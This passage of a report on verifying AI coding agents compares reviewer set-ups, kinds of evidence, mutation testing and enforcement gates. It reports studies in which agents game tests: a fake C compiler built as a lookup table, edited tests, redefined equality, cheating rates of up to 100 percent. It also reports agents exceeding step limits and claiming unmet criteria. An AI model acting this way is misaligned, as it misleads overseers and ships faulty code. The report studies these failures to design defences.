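| GPT-5.5, both phases | 85.1% | 4 of 15 |

The same-model reviewer with both phases did better than the author agent on 11 faults, worse on one and the same on 34 (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple tests). The gain came from a few subtle interactions. In the payment service, for example, the author agent correctly tied each retry key to the user but never tested this. Its tests missed a fault that tied the key to the login session instead, and a similar fault that affected paging through lists, in all 10 fault-run combinations. The reviewer caught 6 of the 10. On the loans service, the author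 agent and the same-model reviewers all found the same 14 of 15 faults.

The fresh context may not account for all ten points, because the two-phase reviewer also used about 126,000 extra tokens per run (tokens are the units of text that a model processes) and received the mutants. The experiment had no condition in which the author agent wrote more tests with the same extra tokens and mutants. The results support a separate testing effort in a fresh context with its own budget.

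GPT-5.5, the reviewer from the other provider, did worse than the same-model reviewer on 13 faults and better on none. This result is harder to interpret because GPT-5.5 also used only about 70,000 tokens and Sion and April compared just one pair of models, so provider, ability and effort all changed together. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that a reviewer from another company will find more faults, but it can't show that model diversity is worthless.

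#### What each phase contributed

With 46 faults and five runs, there were 230 chances to detect a fault. The two-phase, same-model reviewer detected the fault in 220 of them. Of these, 186 were caught by tests from both phases, 27 only by tests from the specification phase, and 7 only by tests from the code phase. For GPT-5.5 the split was 106, 78 and 13. Sion and April conclude that the specification phase accounts for most of the detection. But when each phase was run on its own, the code phase did slightly better. In the combined condition, the code phase started with the tests from the specification phase, so some of the specification phase's lead probably comes from going first.

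A better argument for starting without the code is that this exposes ambiguities. Sion and April had deliberately left open whether an empty retry key is valid. The same-model reviewer raised this question in three of five runs with the specification phase alone and in all five with both phases, but never when it was given the program from the start. A program already contains some answer to every open question, which probably makes the question harder to notice. But GPT-5.5 also started from the specification and never raised the question about the empty key.

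#### Correct programs that the gate blocked

Every program the author agent wrote was correct, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a gate would stop a bad one. A gate that required programs to pass all the same-model reviewer's tests would have wrongly blocked 14 of 15.

A defect in the test harness caused about half of the 42 blocks across the four reviewer arrangements. The harness called every test function without arguments, so any test designed to run with several inputs crashed on every program, including the reference. These crashes accounted for 282 of the 323 reviewer tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. In one run, an author agent noticed the defect, explained it, and left its program unchanged.

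When Sion and April reran the scoring with those tests working, the two-phase, same-model reviewer still blocked 8 correct programs, each single phase blocked 6, and GPT-5.5 blocked none. The detection results barely changed. Only 0.7 to 2.3 percent of the reviewers' tests were actually wrong, but each program had dozens of tests, and one wrong test is enough to block a merge. A gate therefore needs to record tests that couldn't run as indeterminate and give the author agent a way to dispute tests that go beyond the specification.

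### Two reviews by one model, or one each by two

A team that can pay for two reviews can use the same model twice or add a different one. Song (2026) compared these options in October in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 10 code modules, 10 tutorials and 10 presentation scripts, all in Korean, and planted five errors in each, or 150 overall. The reviewers were Claude itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study ran 900 review sessions across ten arrangements, and a program matched the findings to the planted errors by location and keywords.

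Together, one Claude review in a fresh context and one GPT-5.4 review found 85 of the 150 errors, or 56.7 percent. Two Claude reviews, each in a fresh context, found 64, or 42.7 percent. The difference of 14 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 6.7 to 22 points.

Most of the gain from adding a second model could have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. In the same run, a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, leaving out one item where a session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.18), so it is unclear whether mixing models adds anything beyond the benefit of a better reviewer.

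Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, with 65 missed by both. Independent reviewers with those miss rates would both have missed about 54. Applying the joint-miss formula to these counts gives a correlation of 0.31, a little below the 0.4 in the earlier example.

The weaker reviewers added little. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised coverage only from 56.7 to 58 percent. F1 combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that are real. On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0 when it could see the original request and 27.0 when it couldn't, compared with 28.6 for a fresh Claude review. Results also varied by type of work. Fresh Claude reviews had the highest F1 on code, but all six arrangements with another company's model beat all four Claude arrangements on tutorials. A second model also raises its own false alarms, such as reporting that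 a tool familiar to the author model doesn't exist.

#### Exclusions and confounds

Song audited the session records before the final analysis and removed 44 sessions. Fourteen were failed calls to the other companies' models. The other 30 came from one run in which Claude reviewed its own work in the same conversation. In that run, 92 percent of the finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song could not confirm that the descriptions were unedited model output. The remaining Claude records also lack the raw output, so nobody can fully verify them.

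With the excluded run counted, fresh reviews scored better than reviews in the original conversation (p = 0.021 before correction for multiple tests). Without it, the scores were 28.6 and 27.1, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.26). The study's evidence for a fresh context is therefore weaker than that from Sion and April's experiment, although a repeated review in the same conversation did score significantly worse than a fresh one.

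The comparison of models has problems too. GPT-5.4 differed from Claude in ability as well as in origin, and it ran in a tool that could read local files. Of the 30 Claude reviews in the main run, 20 were in English, but the matching program compared them with Korean text and may have missed some correct findings. That would exaggerate the advantage of adding GPT-5.4. Claude's results also varied widely, with 56, 37 and 29 errors found in its three runs. Across all combinations of runs, the mixed pair found 44.7 to 56.7 percent of the errors and the Claude pair found 30.0 to 42.7 percent, so the mixed pair always found more, but the size of the gap varied.

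### Claude and Codex review each other's code

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang et al., July 2026) tested a pairing that many developers use, with each model reviewing the other's code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read the problem and the draft and, without running any code, returned either the draft or a changed version. The paper counts a failing draft that passed the hidden tests after review as a fix, and a passing draft that failed them after review as a regression.

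| Author | Reviewer | Passed before review | Fixes | Regressions | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 26 | 5 | 89.7% |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 21 | 6 | 84.5% |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 3 | 13 | 82.8% |

Claude's review added 21 passing programs to Codex's total, while Codex's review of its own drafts added 15, so most of the benefit did not require a different model. No pairing beat Claude working alone. When Claude reviewed Codex's drafts, the pair solved two fewer programs than Claude did by itself, at almost twice the cost per task.

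Xiang and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the reviewer's strength relative to the author's, which fits all four rows. Their design can't prove this, because a strong author also leaves a reviewer less to fix. Claude's drafts included only 10 failing programs that a reviewer could repair and 106 working ones that it could damage. After review, the difference between the two mixed pairings was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

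The 13 regressions were partly due to the set-up. The reviewer always had to return a program, and Codex sometimes replaced a working solution with one that failed. Sion and April forbid their reviewers to repair code because a reviewer who fixes the program becomes a second author. Codex would probably have done less harm if it could only report findings and the author agent could test each one before changing anything. The contest problems were also single files, so we can learn little from them about reviewing a change spread over a large codebase.

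### When a second model helps

In these three experiments, a model from another company helped when it was at least as good at the work as the reviewer it joined or replaced. Otherwise, it made no difference or made the results worse. None of the experiments changed the provider while keeping ability constant, so they don't separate the effect of using a different provider from the effect of ability.

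Gorbett and colleagues come closest to doing so, in a study where 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations rather than its written answer. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 8.9 percent for cross-family pairs and 9.8 percent for same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse.

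The formula explains most of this. With a miss rate of q = 0.3, lowering the correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint misses from 16.6 to 14.5 percent. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each reviewer's miss rate to 0.25 cuts them to 13 percent. Modestly improving the reviewers can therefore reduce joint misses more than mixing model families usually does.

A team should therefore start with the strongest reviewer it can get, in a fresh context, and add another model only if that model is comparably good at the same kind of work. Choosing models from different providers is a poor way to ensure that they miss different defects. A more reliable method is to plant defects in the team's own code and count how many are missed by both reviewers in each candidate pair, using two sessions of the best model as the comparison. Song's results suggest that the answer may differ between code and documentation,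 so one test may not be enough for a whole pipeline.

Some shared failures will occur whichever models are chosen. Ambiguous specifications were behind many of the joint failures that Ron and colleagues traced, and a model from another company is likely to misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. Asking the person who wrote the specification takes less effort than adding a third reviewer and is more likely to work.

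## What evidence must a stage produce before it is accepted?

Even a strong reviewer in a fresh context needs more than the coding agent's account of its work. Suppose the agent opens its pull request for the payment service with the note "Retries are safe and all tests pass." The gate should treat that note as a claim to check. Sion and April apply this rule to everything the building side produces, so even the coding agent's own tests don't count as evidence on their own.

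The rule applies to the agent's tests because they come from the same reading of the specification as the code. If that reading is wrong, the tests and code can agree and both be wrong. In *Maintaining Code Quality at Agent Speed*, an article about their team at Salesforce, Sharma and Garrote warn that agents readily produce hundreds of tests, which can assert the wrong behaviour or lock in a mistake.

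A signal can also mislead when nobody misreads it. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline at MewDesign, which sells an AI design product. Its deployment system once returned a success code for a release request before the running service had changed, so the code proved only that the request had arrived. The pipeline now also checks which version is running and whether it is healthy.

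### What each kind of evidence establishes

The table below runs roughly from weak to strong, using the payment service.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The coding agent's report | What the agent states about its work | Anything in it |
| A log that the agent could not edit | A command ran and gave this output | The command may have tested very little |
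| A passing visible test | The code gives the expected result in a case the agent could see | The agent may have fitted the code to that case |
| A passing held-out test | The same, in a case the agent could not see | Other cases, or the test itself |
| A property checked on generated inputs | A rule held in thousands of varied cases | Cases the generator never produces |
| A machine-checked proof | The rule holds in every case the proof covers | The rule, or the assumptions about the environment |
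| Behaviour in use | The running service handled real requests correctly | Rare events that have not happened yet |

One kind of evidence cannot replace another, even if it ranks higher. A proof about the code cannot show that the new version is running. Nor does a healthy service show that duplicate requests are handled correctly, since it may not have received one yet. Pang and colleagues therefore list the required claims separately, and each needs its own evidence.

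The fifth row refers to property-based testing, in which a program generates many inputs and the test checks that a rule holds for all of them, instead of comparing one input with one expected result. For the payment service, the program could generate thousands of sequences of payments, retries, timeouts and restarts, and the test would check after each sequence that no key had led to two charges. Sion and April also include forbidden steps, such as refunding a payment that the service never collected.

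When nobody knows the exact right answer for a generated input, a metamorphic test compares two runs. For example, sending every payment request twice with the same key should leave the same balances as sending each request once.

### Why tests weaken when an agent works to pass them

A test suite samples a small part of what a program can do. It works well as a spot check on code written to satisfy the specification, but less well when an agent edits its code until the visible tests pass. The agent stops at the first program that passes, and far more programs can pass a few dozen tests than satisfy the whole specification.

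The evaluation gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate, and it measures how far the visible tests overstate success. If 19 of 20 pull requests pass the visible tests and 14 pass hidden tests written from the same specification, the gap is 95 − 70 = 25 percentage points. The hidden tests must not require anything beyond the specification, or they will fail correct programs and inflate the gap. This happened in a pilot by Sion and April on 20 small tasks, where the only program that failed its hidden tests was tested for behaviour that the specification had left open.

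Agents can also pass other automatic checks without meeting their purpose. Sharma and Garrote warn that when a gate bans mocks (stand-ins for real components) from tests, an agent may write a thin wrapper that does the same job under another name. When a gate requires higher coverage (more lines of code run by the tests), the agent may add tests that run the lines without checking their logic.

### SpecBench and the gap on large programs

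*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 30 programs that agents had to build from a specification and a bare outline of the code. The gap for each program was the share of visible tests it passed minus the share of held-out tests it passed. The reference versions ranged from a 1,500-line parser for a data format to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. On average, each task had 59 visible tests, which covered one feature at a time, and 93 held-out tests, which combined features in ways the specification already required. For a database, separate visible tests covered joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test might need all three in one query.

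The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap was 21 points for programs whose reference version had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those above 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. However, size was only a rough predictor (R² = 0.21).

In the most extreme case Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. This version passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search program that managed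 the run chose the table because it had the higher visible score. An orchestrator that uses visible tests to pick the best of several attempts could make the same choice.

Such exploits were rare. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out tests, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues call the measure a "reward hacking gap", though the name suggests more intent than they usually found. A gate that required every visible test to pass would have accepted this database but rejected the fake compiler, which failed 3 percent of them.

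Adding combined tests to the visible suite cut the gap on the database task from 35 to 9 points, but it widened the gap on the C compiler task by 25 points and barely changed it on several others.

These runs used models from early 2026 or before, such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, Sion and April found no gap on their three services, since all 15 programs passed every hidden test. But the services were small, and Sion and April had rewritten one specification after an early pilot to settle four subtle points. Their result shows that a strong model with a precise specification can close the gap, but it doesn't show that this would happen on a program of 50,000 lines.

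Even small programs can pass every visible test and still contain faults. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6 and 18.8 percent of the programs that passed every visible functional and security test failed hidden ones, depending on the method. In one set of 55 cases, every program passed the visible tests, so the feedback loop triggered no revisions, but five programs failed the hidden tests. More rounds of feedback would not have helped, because no visible test revealed the faults.

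### Tests that contradict the specification

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested what an agent does when it can see that the tests and the specification disagree, which an evaluation gap doesn't reveal. They took short programming problems from one benchmark and repairs to real software projects from another, and changed the tests so that no correct solution could pass. One version altered a single expected result, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. Any pass meant the agent had departed from the specification, so they called the pass rate the cheating rate.

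The main instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. When a single result was altered, GPT-5 still cheated on 76 percent of the software repairs, but only 2.9 percent of the short problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote a special case for the test input, or redefined "equals" so every comparison came out true. Some counted the calls to a function so it could return a different answer the second time.

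Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 percent on the short problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66 to 54 percent on the repairs. An option to stop and flag the task for a person then lowered the repair rate to 9 percent, although it lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

Results for newer models differ widely. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 each cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks in ImpossibleBench. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) used 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its attempts, and four other models in 65 to 100 percent. The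 two studies used different tasks and different Claude models, so they can't show how much of the contrast comes from better training.

Ozer and Nti had given the agents an ambiguous goal by telling them to follow the specification but also that the task would be accepted once all tests passed. They then added an instruction that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 attempts that followed. Adding such an instruction takes almost no effort, but it may be less effective on large tasks, because GPT-5 often cheated on the repairs despite strict wording.

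Models also get unearned passes on benchmarks that were not deliberately made impossible. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined passes on five such benchmarks and found that confirmed violations had generally become more common with each model release before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. The evaluator METR estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, measured in human working time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

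### What hiding the tests costs

Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero in the ImpossibleBench experiments, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measures the benefit of visible tests for agents that handled a series of requests on the same code. When GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 could see the tests for earlier requests, their pass rates rose by 4 to 5 points. The tests showed them when a change broke existing behaviour, and also revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on.

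A reasonable compromise is to show the coding agent the tests for existing behaviour but hide the tests that decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable. The visible tests should be read-only. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only access preserved the agents' performance and stopped them from editing tests, although they could still write special cases to pass them.

### Mutation testing, step by step

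Hidden tests are useful only if they would fail on faulty code. Mutation testing checks this by breaking the code on purpose. A simplified version of the payment code might look like this:

```
def pay(user, key, card, amount):
    slot = (user, key)
    with lock(slot):           # a second request waits here
        saved = results.get(slot)
        if saved:
            if saved.amount != amount:
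                return error("key reused with another amount")
            return saved.answer
        answer = charge(card, amount)
        results[slot] = Record(amount, answer)
        return answer
```

Suppose the suite has three tests. They check that a first payment charges the card once, that a retry returns the same answer without a second charge, and that a repeated key with a different amount returns an error. All three pass. A tool then makes one small change to the code, runs the tests, restores the code and makes the next change. Each changed version is called a mutant, and the tests "kill" it if at least one of them fails.

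| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the line that stores the record | Killed: the retry charges the card again |
| Replace `!=` with `==` | Killed: an ordinary retry returns an error |
| Remove the lock | Survives: no test sends simultaneous requests |
| Replace `(user, key)` with `key` | Survives: no test has two customers using the same key |
| Replace `if saved` with `if saved is not None` | Survives: the code behaves exactly as before |

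The last mutant is equivalent to the original, so no test could kill it and it doesn't count:

mutation score = killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 2 / (5 − 1) = 50%

The other two survivors show which tests to add. One test should send two requests at once, and another should give two customers the same key. Adding both raises the score to 100 percent.

The code still has a serious fault. If the service crashes after charging the card but before storing the record, a retry charges the customer again. Mutation testing can't reveal this because it alters existing code, and the code that should handle a crash is missing. Only somebody who starts from the specification is likely to notice that it's missing.

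The mutation scores in Sion and April's experiment call for similar caution. The author agent's tests had a median score of 95.2 percent but missed about 15 percent of the planted faults. The tests from the two-phase, same-model reviewer scored 99.3 percent and missed under 5 percent. Most mutants are crude and easy to catch, so a low score is a clear sign of weak tests, while a high score is much less evidence that the tests are good.

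### Tests written before and after reading the code

A reviewer that writes tests before seeing the code has to work out the expected results from the specification. Sion and April would also give the reviewer the approved contract and the names of the functions it can call. If the coding agent misread the specification, its code will probably fail these tests, but if the reviewer misread it, correct code will fail too.

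A reviewer that has read the code can aim its tests more precisely. It can test what happens when two requests compete for a lock, try values on either side of a limit, and write tests for surviving mutants. But it may mistake what the code does for what the code should do, so the second phase of Sion and April's method can add tests but can't change the frozen ones. In their experiment, each phase caught some faults the other missed.

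A reviewer that can see a correct program may still write tests that are too strict. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks from specifications while able to see a correct reference program, and none produced faithful checks for more than 63 percent of the 291 tasks. The false alarms came from checks that asserted more than the specification required. Sion and April's study reports a far lower error rate, but it counts individual tests, not the whole set for a task. A reviewer's failing test therefore needs evidence too, and it should cite the sentence in the specification that it enforces.

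### Evidence for one exact version

Suppose the retry tests pass, a reviewer asks for clearer log messages, and the coding agent changes the file again. The pull request has the same title and the checks are still green, but they belong to code that no longer exists. Pang and colleagues prevent this by tying each piece of evidence to a commit, a saved version of the code with its own identifier. A record for the payment service could read:

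```
claim:     simultaneous requests with one key charge once
artifact:  log of CI run 5120
version:   commit 7c1e90
verifier:  CI
result:    pass
time:      14:16 UTC
```

A change can go forward only if every required claim has a recorded pass on the current commit. Human approvals follow the same rule, so approval of one version of a plan doesn't cover the next.

The MewDesign pipeline applied the rule one afternoon in July 2026. At 14:59, a review led to a new commit on a change that had already passed its tests, which invalidated the earlier approval and evidence. At 15:56, the reviewing agent found that the required CI results were for an earlier version of the branch the change would merge into, so it stopped instead of reusing them.

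This is a single episode, reported by the people who built the system. Their audit covered five pull requests that had reached the point of a test release. Three went ahead and two stopped before merging. The audit can't show how often stale evidence gets through. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that a new commit can still arrive between the version check and the action that depends on it, a weakness much like the double charge.

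The rule makes no exception for small edits, so correcting a comment invalidates as much evidence as adding payment logic. This requires extra test runs, but otherwise an agent would have to judge whether a change was too small to matter, and the gate would again depend on an agent's unverified claim.

### Who may declare the work finished

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which a working agent can only propose that a task is complete. A separate verifier with read-only access to the work decides whether to accept the claim.

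The agent's proposal needs two records. The first covers the state of the work (done, partial or not fixed), who owns it, who is accountable for it, and which questions remain open. The second contains the supporting evidence, with its source and quality, and lists what is missing. The verifier accepts the claim only if 11 conditions hold, including that the success criteria are current, the evidence reaches a required level, and no veto or unresolved obstacle remains. If a record is absent or a condition is unclear, the task stays unfinished. The orchestrator can't change "partial" to "complete" in its summary, and the agent can't fill in the first record after announcing the result.

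Pang and colleagues also divide authority over releases. Their coding agent can't merge release branches, their release agent can't treat an accepted request as a finished release, and only people can release to production.

Nguyen and Tran report that the verifier admitted 1,791 of 1,800 claims with a known outcome, or 99.5 percent. This rate is weak evidence of the gate's quality, since a verifier that approved everything would score even higher. Almost all the events came from one high-volume source, and only 17 came from production. The study documents a workable set of rules but doesn't show that they reduce false completions.

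It also shows the risk of giving a checker veto power. A second checker ran in the background without that power. Only 2 of its 518 blocking verdicts were correct, and Nguyen and Tran kept it advisory.

### The assurance report

All this evidence has to reach the person or program that makes the decision. In the assurance report that Sion and April propose, each requirement's status comes with the methods behind it, the strength of the evidence, and what the checks did not cover. For the payment code above, with the two extra tests added, it might look like this:

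| Requirement | Status | Evidence on commit 7c1e90 |
|---|---|---|
| A retry never causes a second charge | Verified | 10,000 generated sequences without a crash; all non-equivalent mutants killed |
| A key reused with another amount returns an error | Verified | Held-out tests |
| A crash never causes a second charge | Violated | Charge, crash, restart, retry: two charges |
| Simultaneous requests to different copies of the service charge once | Not verified | The test environment runs only one copy |

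If the crash test is the only failure among 200 tests, the overall pass rate is still 99.5 percent, and the missing test for several copies doesn't lower it. Sion and April reject an overall score because nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number. The fake C compiler is an example of what can go wrong when a program chooses by score.

A program can check a report automatically by applying a rule to its separate entries, for instance that every requirement about charging customers must have the status "verified". People then need to read only the reports that break the rule. A single score is also quick to read and easy to automate, which matters to a company that merges thousands of changes a day, but it lets a strong result on one requirement make up for a failure on another.

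It is unknown whether such reports lead to better decisions. Sion and April did not generate any in their experiment, and they call for a study comparing the reports with ordinary CI results. The "not verified" entries will probably be the hardest to handle, because any accurate report on a large system will have many of them, and people who see the same long list on every change may stop reading it.

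## How does a failed check stop the work?

An entry marked "violated" in an assurance report does not stop the work by itself. The payment service's report shows that a crash can lead to two charges, but the faulty code stays out of the product only if something blocks the merge. In some pipelines an agent reads the result and decides whether to continue, while in others a program decides and the agent cannot overrule it.

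### The gate as a state machine

A state machine is a program that is always in one of a few named states and moves between them only under fixed conditions, called guards. A gate for the payment service could have these states:

| State | What happens | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The coding agent writes or repairs the code | The agent requests a check of one commit: Checking |
| Checking | CI and reviewer agents produce evidence on that commit | Every required claim passes: Passed. A claim fails: Working. Third failure: Escalated |
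| Escalated | Work on the change stops until a person decides | More attempts or a changed criterion: Working. No further interest: Cancelled |
| Passed | The next stage may start | A new commit arrives: Checking |
| Cancelled | The change is dead | None |

When a check can't run, the gate stays in the Checking state and the check doesn't count as failed, because the coding agent can't repair a broken test machine.

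*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a working version that sits on top of ordinary coding agents. A phase can't start until the previous one has ended. A phase can't end if it never started, if the record of a required review is missing, or if a security scan of the new code has not come back clean. After three failed attempts at automatic repair, the work goes to a person. When a person rejects the work at a checkpoint, it returns to the phase under review, not to the beginning of the project, and the count of attempts restarts at zero. The total number of attempts therefore has no limit, but each new set of attempts after a rejection requires a person's decision.

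In Moreira's method, too, the agent can request the next phase but can't approve its own request. The state machine allows only a move to the next phase or a loop between critique and simplification.

### A failed payment test, step by step

Suppose the payment service has this gate, and the code that charges the card before storing the record arrives at it.

1. The coding agent requests a check of commit 7c1e90, and the gate moves to Checking.
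2. A test charges a card, stops the service before it stores the record, restarts it and sends the retry. It counts two charges. The gate returns to Working with one failure recorded, and the merging program rejects the change.
3. The agent now stores the record before charging the card. The double charge is gone, but a second test, which stops the service between the two steps, fails. The retry reports success for a payment that never took place. The gate records a second failure.
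4. The agent changes the code to store a record marked "pending" before the charge. After a restart, the service asks the card company whether that payment went through before it charges again. Both tests pass.
5. The gate stays in Checking until the other required claims have also passed on this third commit, since results from the first two no longer count. Then it moves to Passed.

A third failure would have sent the change to a person, with the three commits and the sequence that broke each one. All of this assumes the coding agent can't edit the tests, raise the limit or set the state to Passed.

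### Three modes of enforcement

Hartman (2026), in *Introducing Consort*, sorts development frameworks by what the agent is able to ignore, and finds three modes of enforcement.

The first mode is persuasion. The agent has instructions to write tests first and never delete one that fails. It may nearly always obey, but the same model that reads the rule can ignore it when that is the easiest way to get a passing result. The second mode is front-loaded structure, in which the framework focuses on a strong specification and plan, then largely relies on the agent to build what they describe. Hartman's example is GitHub's Spec Kit, which checks specifications against checklists but leaves testing optional. The third mode uses controls that the agent can't edit. Code determines the next step, the tests are locked, and only the program that runs the tests can record a pass.

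For the crash test, persuasion means telling the coding agent not to merge while the test fails. Front-loaded structure means the approved plan lists the test and the agent reports having run it. In the third mode, the merging program reads CI's result directly, and the coding agent has no permission to merge.

Persuasion can work well. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, one added instruction stopped seven models from cheating on small contradictory tasks. But when persuasion fails, nothing else stops the work. Moreira saw this with a version of the method built for GitHub Copilot, which did not then let outside programs observe the agent's actions. The phases and criteria were the same as in the other versions, but Moreira estimated that most of the enforcement did nothing. The model reported that it had met the criteria, and no other part of the system could reject that claim. Moreira withdrew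 that version in May 2026. The evidence is a single observation without a comparison group, though it counted against Moreira's own product.

### Consort's locked tests

Consort implements the third mode. Its orchestrator is a state machine that writes no specifications, code or tests. For each unit of work, it creates a temporary branch of a real database, which shares storage with the original until something changes. It then has the agents write a failing test, make it pass and tidy the code. A test counts as passed, or "green", only when the test runner has passed it against such a branch. The list of tests is locked once a person approves it, and the system flags any attempt to delete or weaken a test.

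When a check fails, the coding agent normally gets a limited number of attempts to repair the code, but it can't edit the tests. If a later requirement has legitimately replaced an earlier one, a separate step rewrites only the outdated tests and runs the check again. Any failure still unresolved goes to a person.

The second route is necessary because requirements change. If the shop decides that payment keys should expire after a day, an old test that reuses a key after a week should fail. But this is also the only permitted way to change a test during the work, so wrongly judging a test to be outdated would do the most damage here.

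Hartman built Consort and compared its design with those of four other frameworks, without running them on the same tasks. The claim that enforcement improves code is a hypothesis for a future experiment. Hartman also concedes that Consort is too heavy for a throwaway prototype. BMAD, one of the other four frameworks, gained an orchestrator written in code and gates that only a human can waive while Hartman was revising the paper.

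### Where the control plane relies on the agent

The June 2026 control plane can't force coding agents to register the files they edit. Madatha calls this an honor-system component within an otherwise deterministic design. For every acceptance criterion, the system keeps a list of the files that implement it and the tests that verify it. It doesn't work out these links itself, so the agent has to run a command to register each file. If an agent edits a file without registering it, the edit goes through, and the next check flags the omission by comparing the changed files with the register.

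Permissions have a similar gap. The control plane can reject an agent definition that lists too many tools, but the coding product has to enforce the approved list while the agent runs. Claude Code does this, but Codex, Windsurf and two others do little or nothing to enforce it. The security scan also depends on an accurate log, because a phase needs a scan only if the log shows that the orchestrator handed file-writing work to another agent. An orchestrator that left that handoff out of the log could presumably close the phase without a scan.

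In tests, the system rejected all 45 violations that Madatha planted, including altered files, excessive permissions and dangerous commands. This confirms that the rules run as written, but it is little evidence of how often they would help. In one real build with 26 acceptance criteria, the system did not let the last phase close because one criterion had code but no registered test, a kind of gap the register is meant to expose.

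### A limit of 30 and a loop of 67

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how often agents break a limit that exists only in their instructions. In the study, agents translated a large particle-physics program from Fortran to C++, with an author agent and a reviewer agent taking turns for up to five cycles. In eight runs, an orchestrator called CodeScribe checked every tool call before executing it and counted the steps in each turn. In three other runs, Claude Code followed the same pattern, but its limits were only in the prompt.

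The author agents in the prompted runs often exceeded the step limit even though their prompt stated it, and one took 67 steps when the limit was 30. No turn under CodeScribe exceeded its limit, as expected, because the program cuts the agent off.

With Claude Opus 5, a translated file cost between $0.95 and $1.07 under CodeScribe, against $1.18 and $1.88 in the two prompted runs. With the smaller Sonnet 5, CodeScribe was more expensive, at about $2.00 a file against $1.12 in the single prompted run, and all three Sonnet runs finished only three files. Under CodeScribe, Sonnet's commands failed more often than those of the other models, and every rejected command used up a step. The two set-ups differed in more than their limits, so these figures can't show what enforcement costs, but they do suggest that a strict program needs an agent that can work within its limits.

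CodeScribe returns an error message for a rejected command so the agent can try something else. After several failed steps in a row, it tells the agent to report a blocker, meaning a problem for a person to resolve. A separate gate stops agents from opening a new group of files while three finished groups await approval, or while a waiting group contains a file that failed its check. Only people can write to the file that holds the approvals.

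In Dhruv and colleagues' pipeline, the loop ends without a review if the author agent reports that the work is complete. This is acceptable there because a numerical comparison and a person check the work outside the loop. Copying the loop without those outer checks would be risky, because the author agent could avoid review by reporting that its work is complete.

### An audit of 247 checks

Abdo and Brom studied what happens over several weeks when an agent runs its own gates. They audited nine features, or units of work, in seven of their own projects between 11 September and the end of October 2026. Four features were software, and the other five produced books, a research dossier or a research paper. The agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks.

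The orchestrator was Claude Code, and almost all of its controls were written instructions. It gave each task to a separate executor agent, with a list of the files that agent could change. After each block of tasks, it compared the files in the project folder with an inventory taken at the start of the round. It was supposed to stop if it found a change that no task had declared.

It flagged 11 of 247 checks, and the check stopped the round in four of those cases:

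| Origin of the undeclared change | Flagged | Stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud program that synchronises files | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, acting on the authors' request or authorisation | 3 | 0 |
| A verification command that rebuilt files | 1 | 0 |
| The executor agent, which ran an extra syntax check | 1 | 1 |

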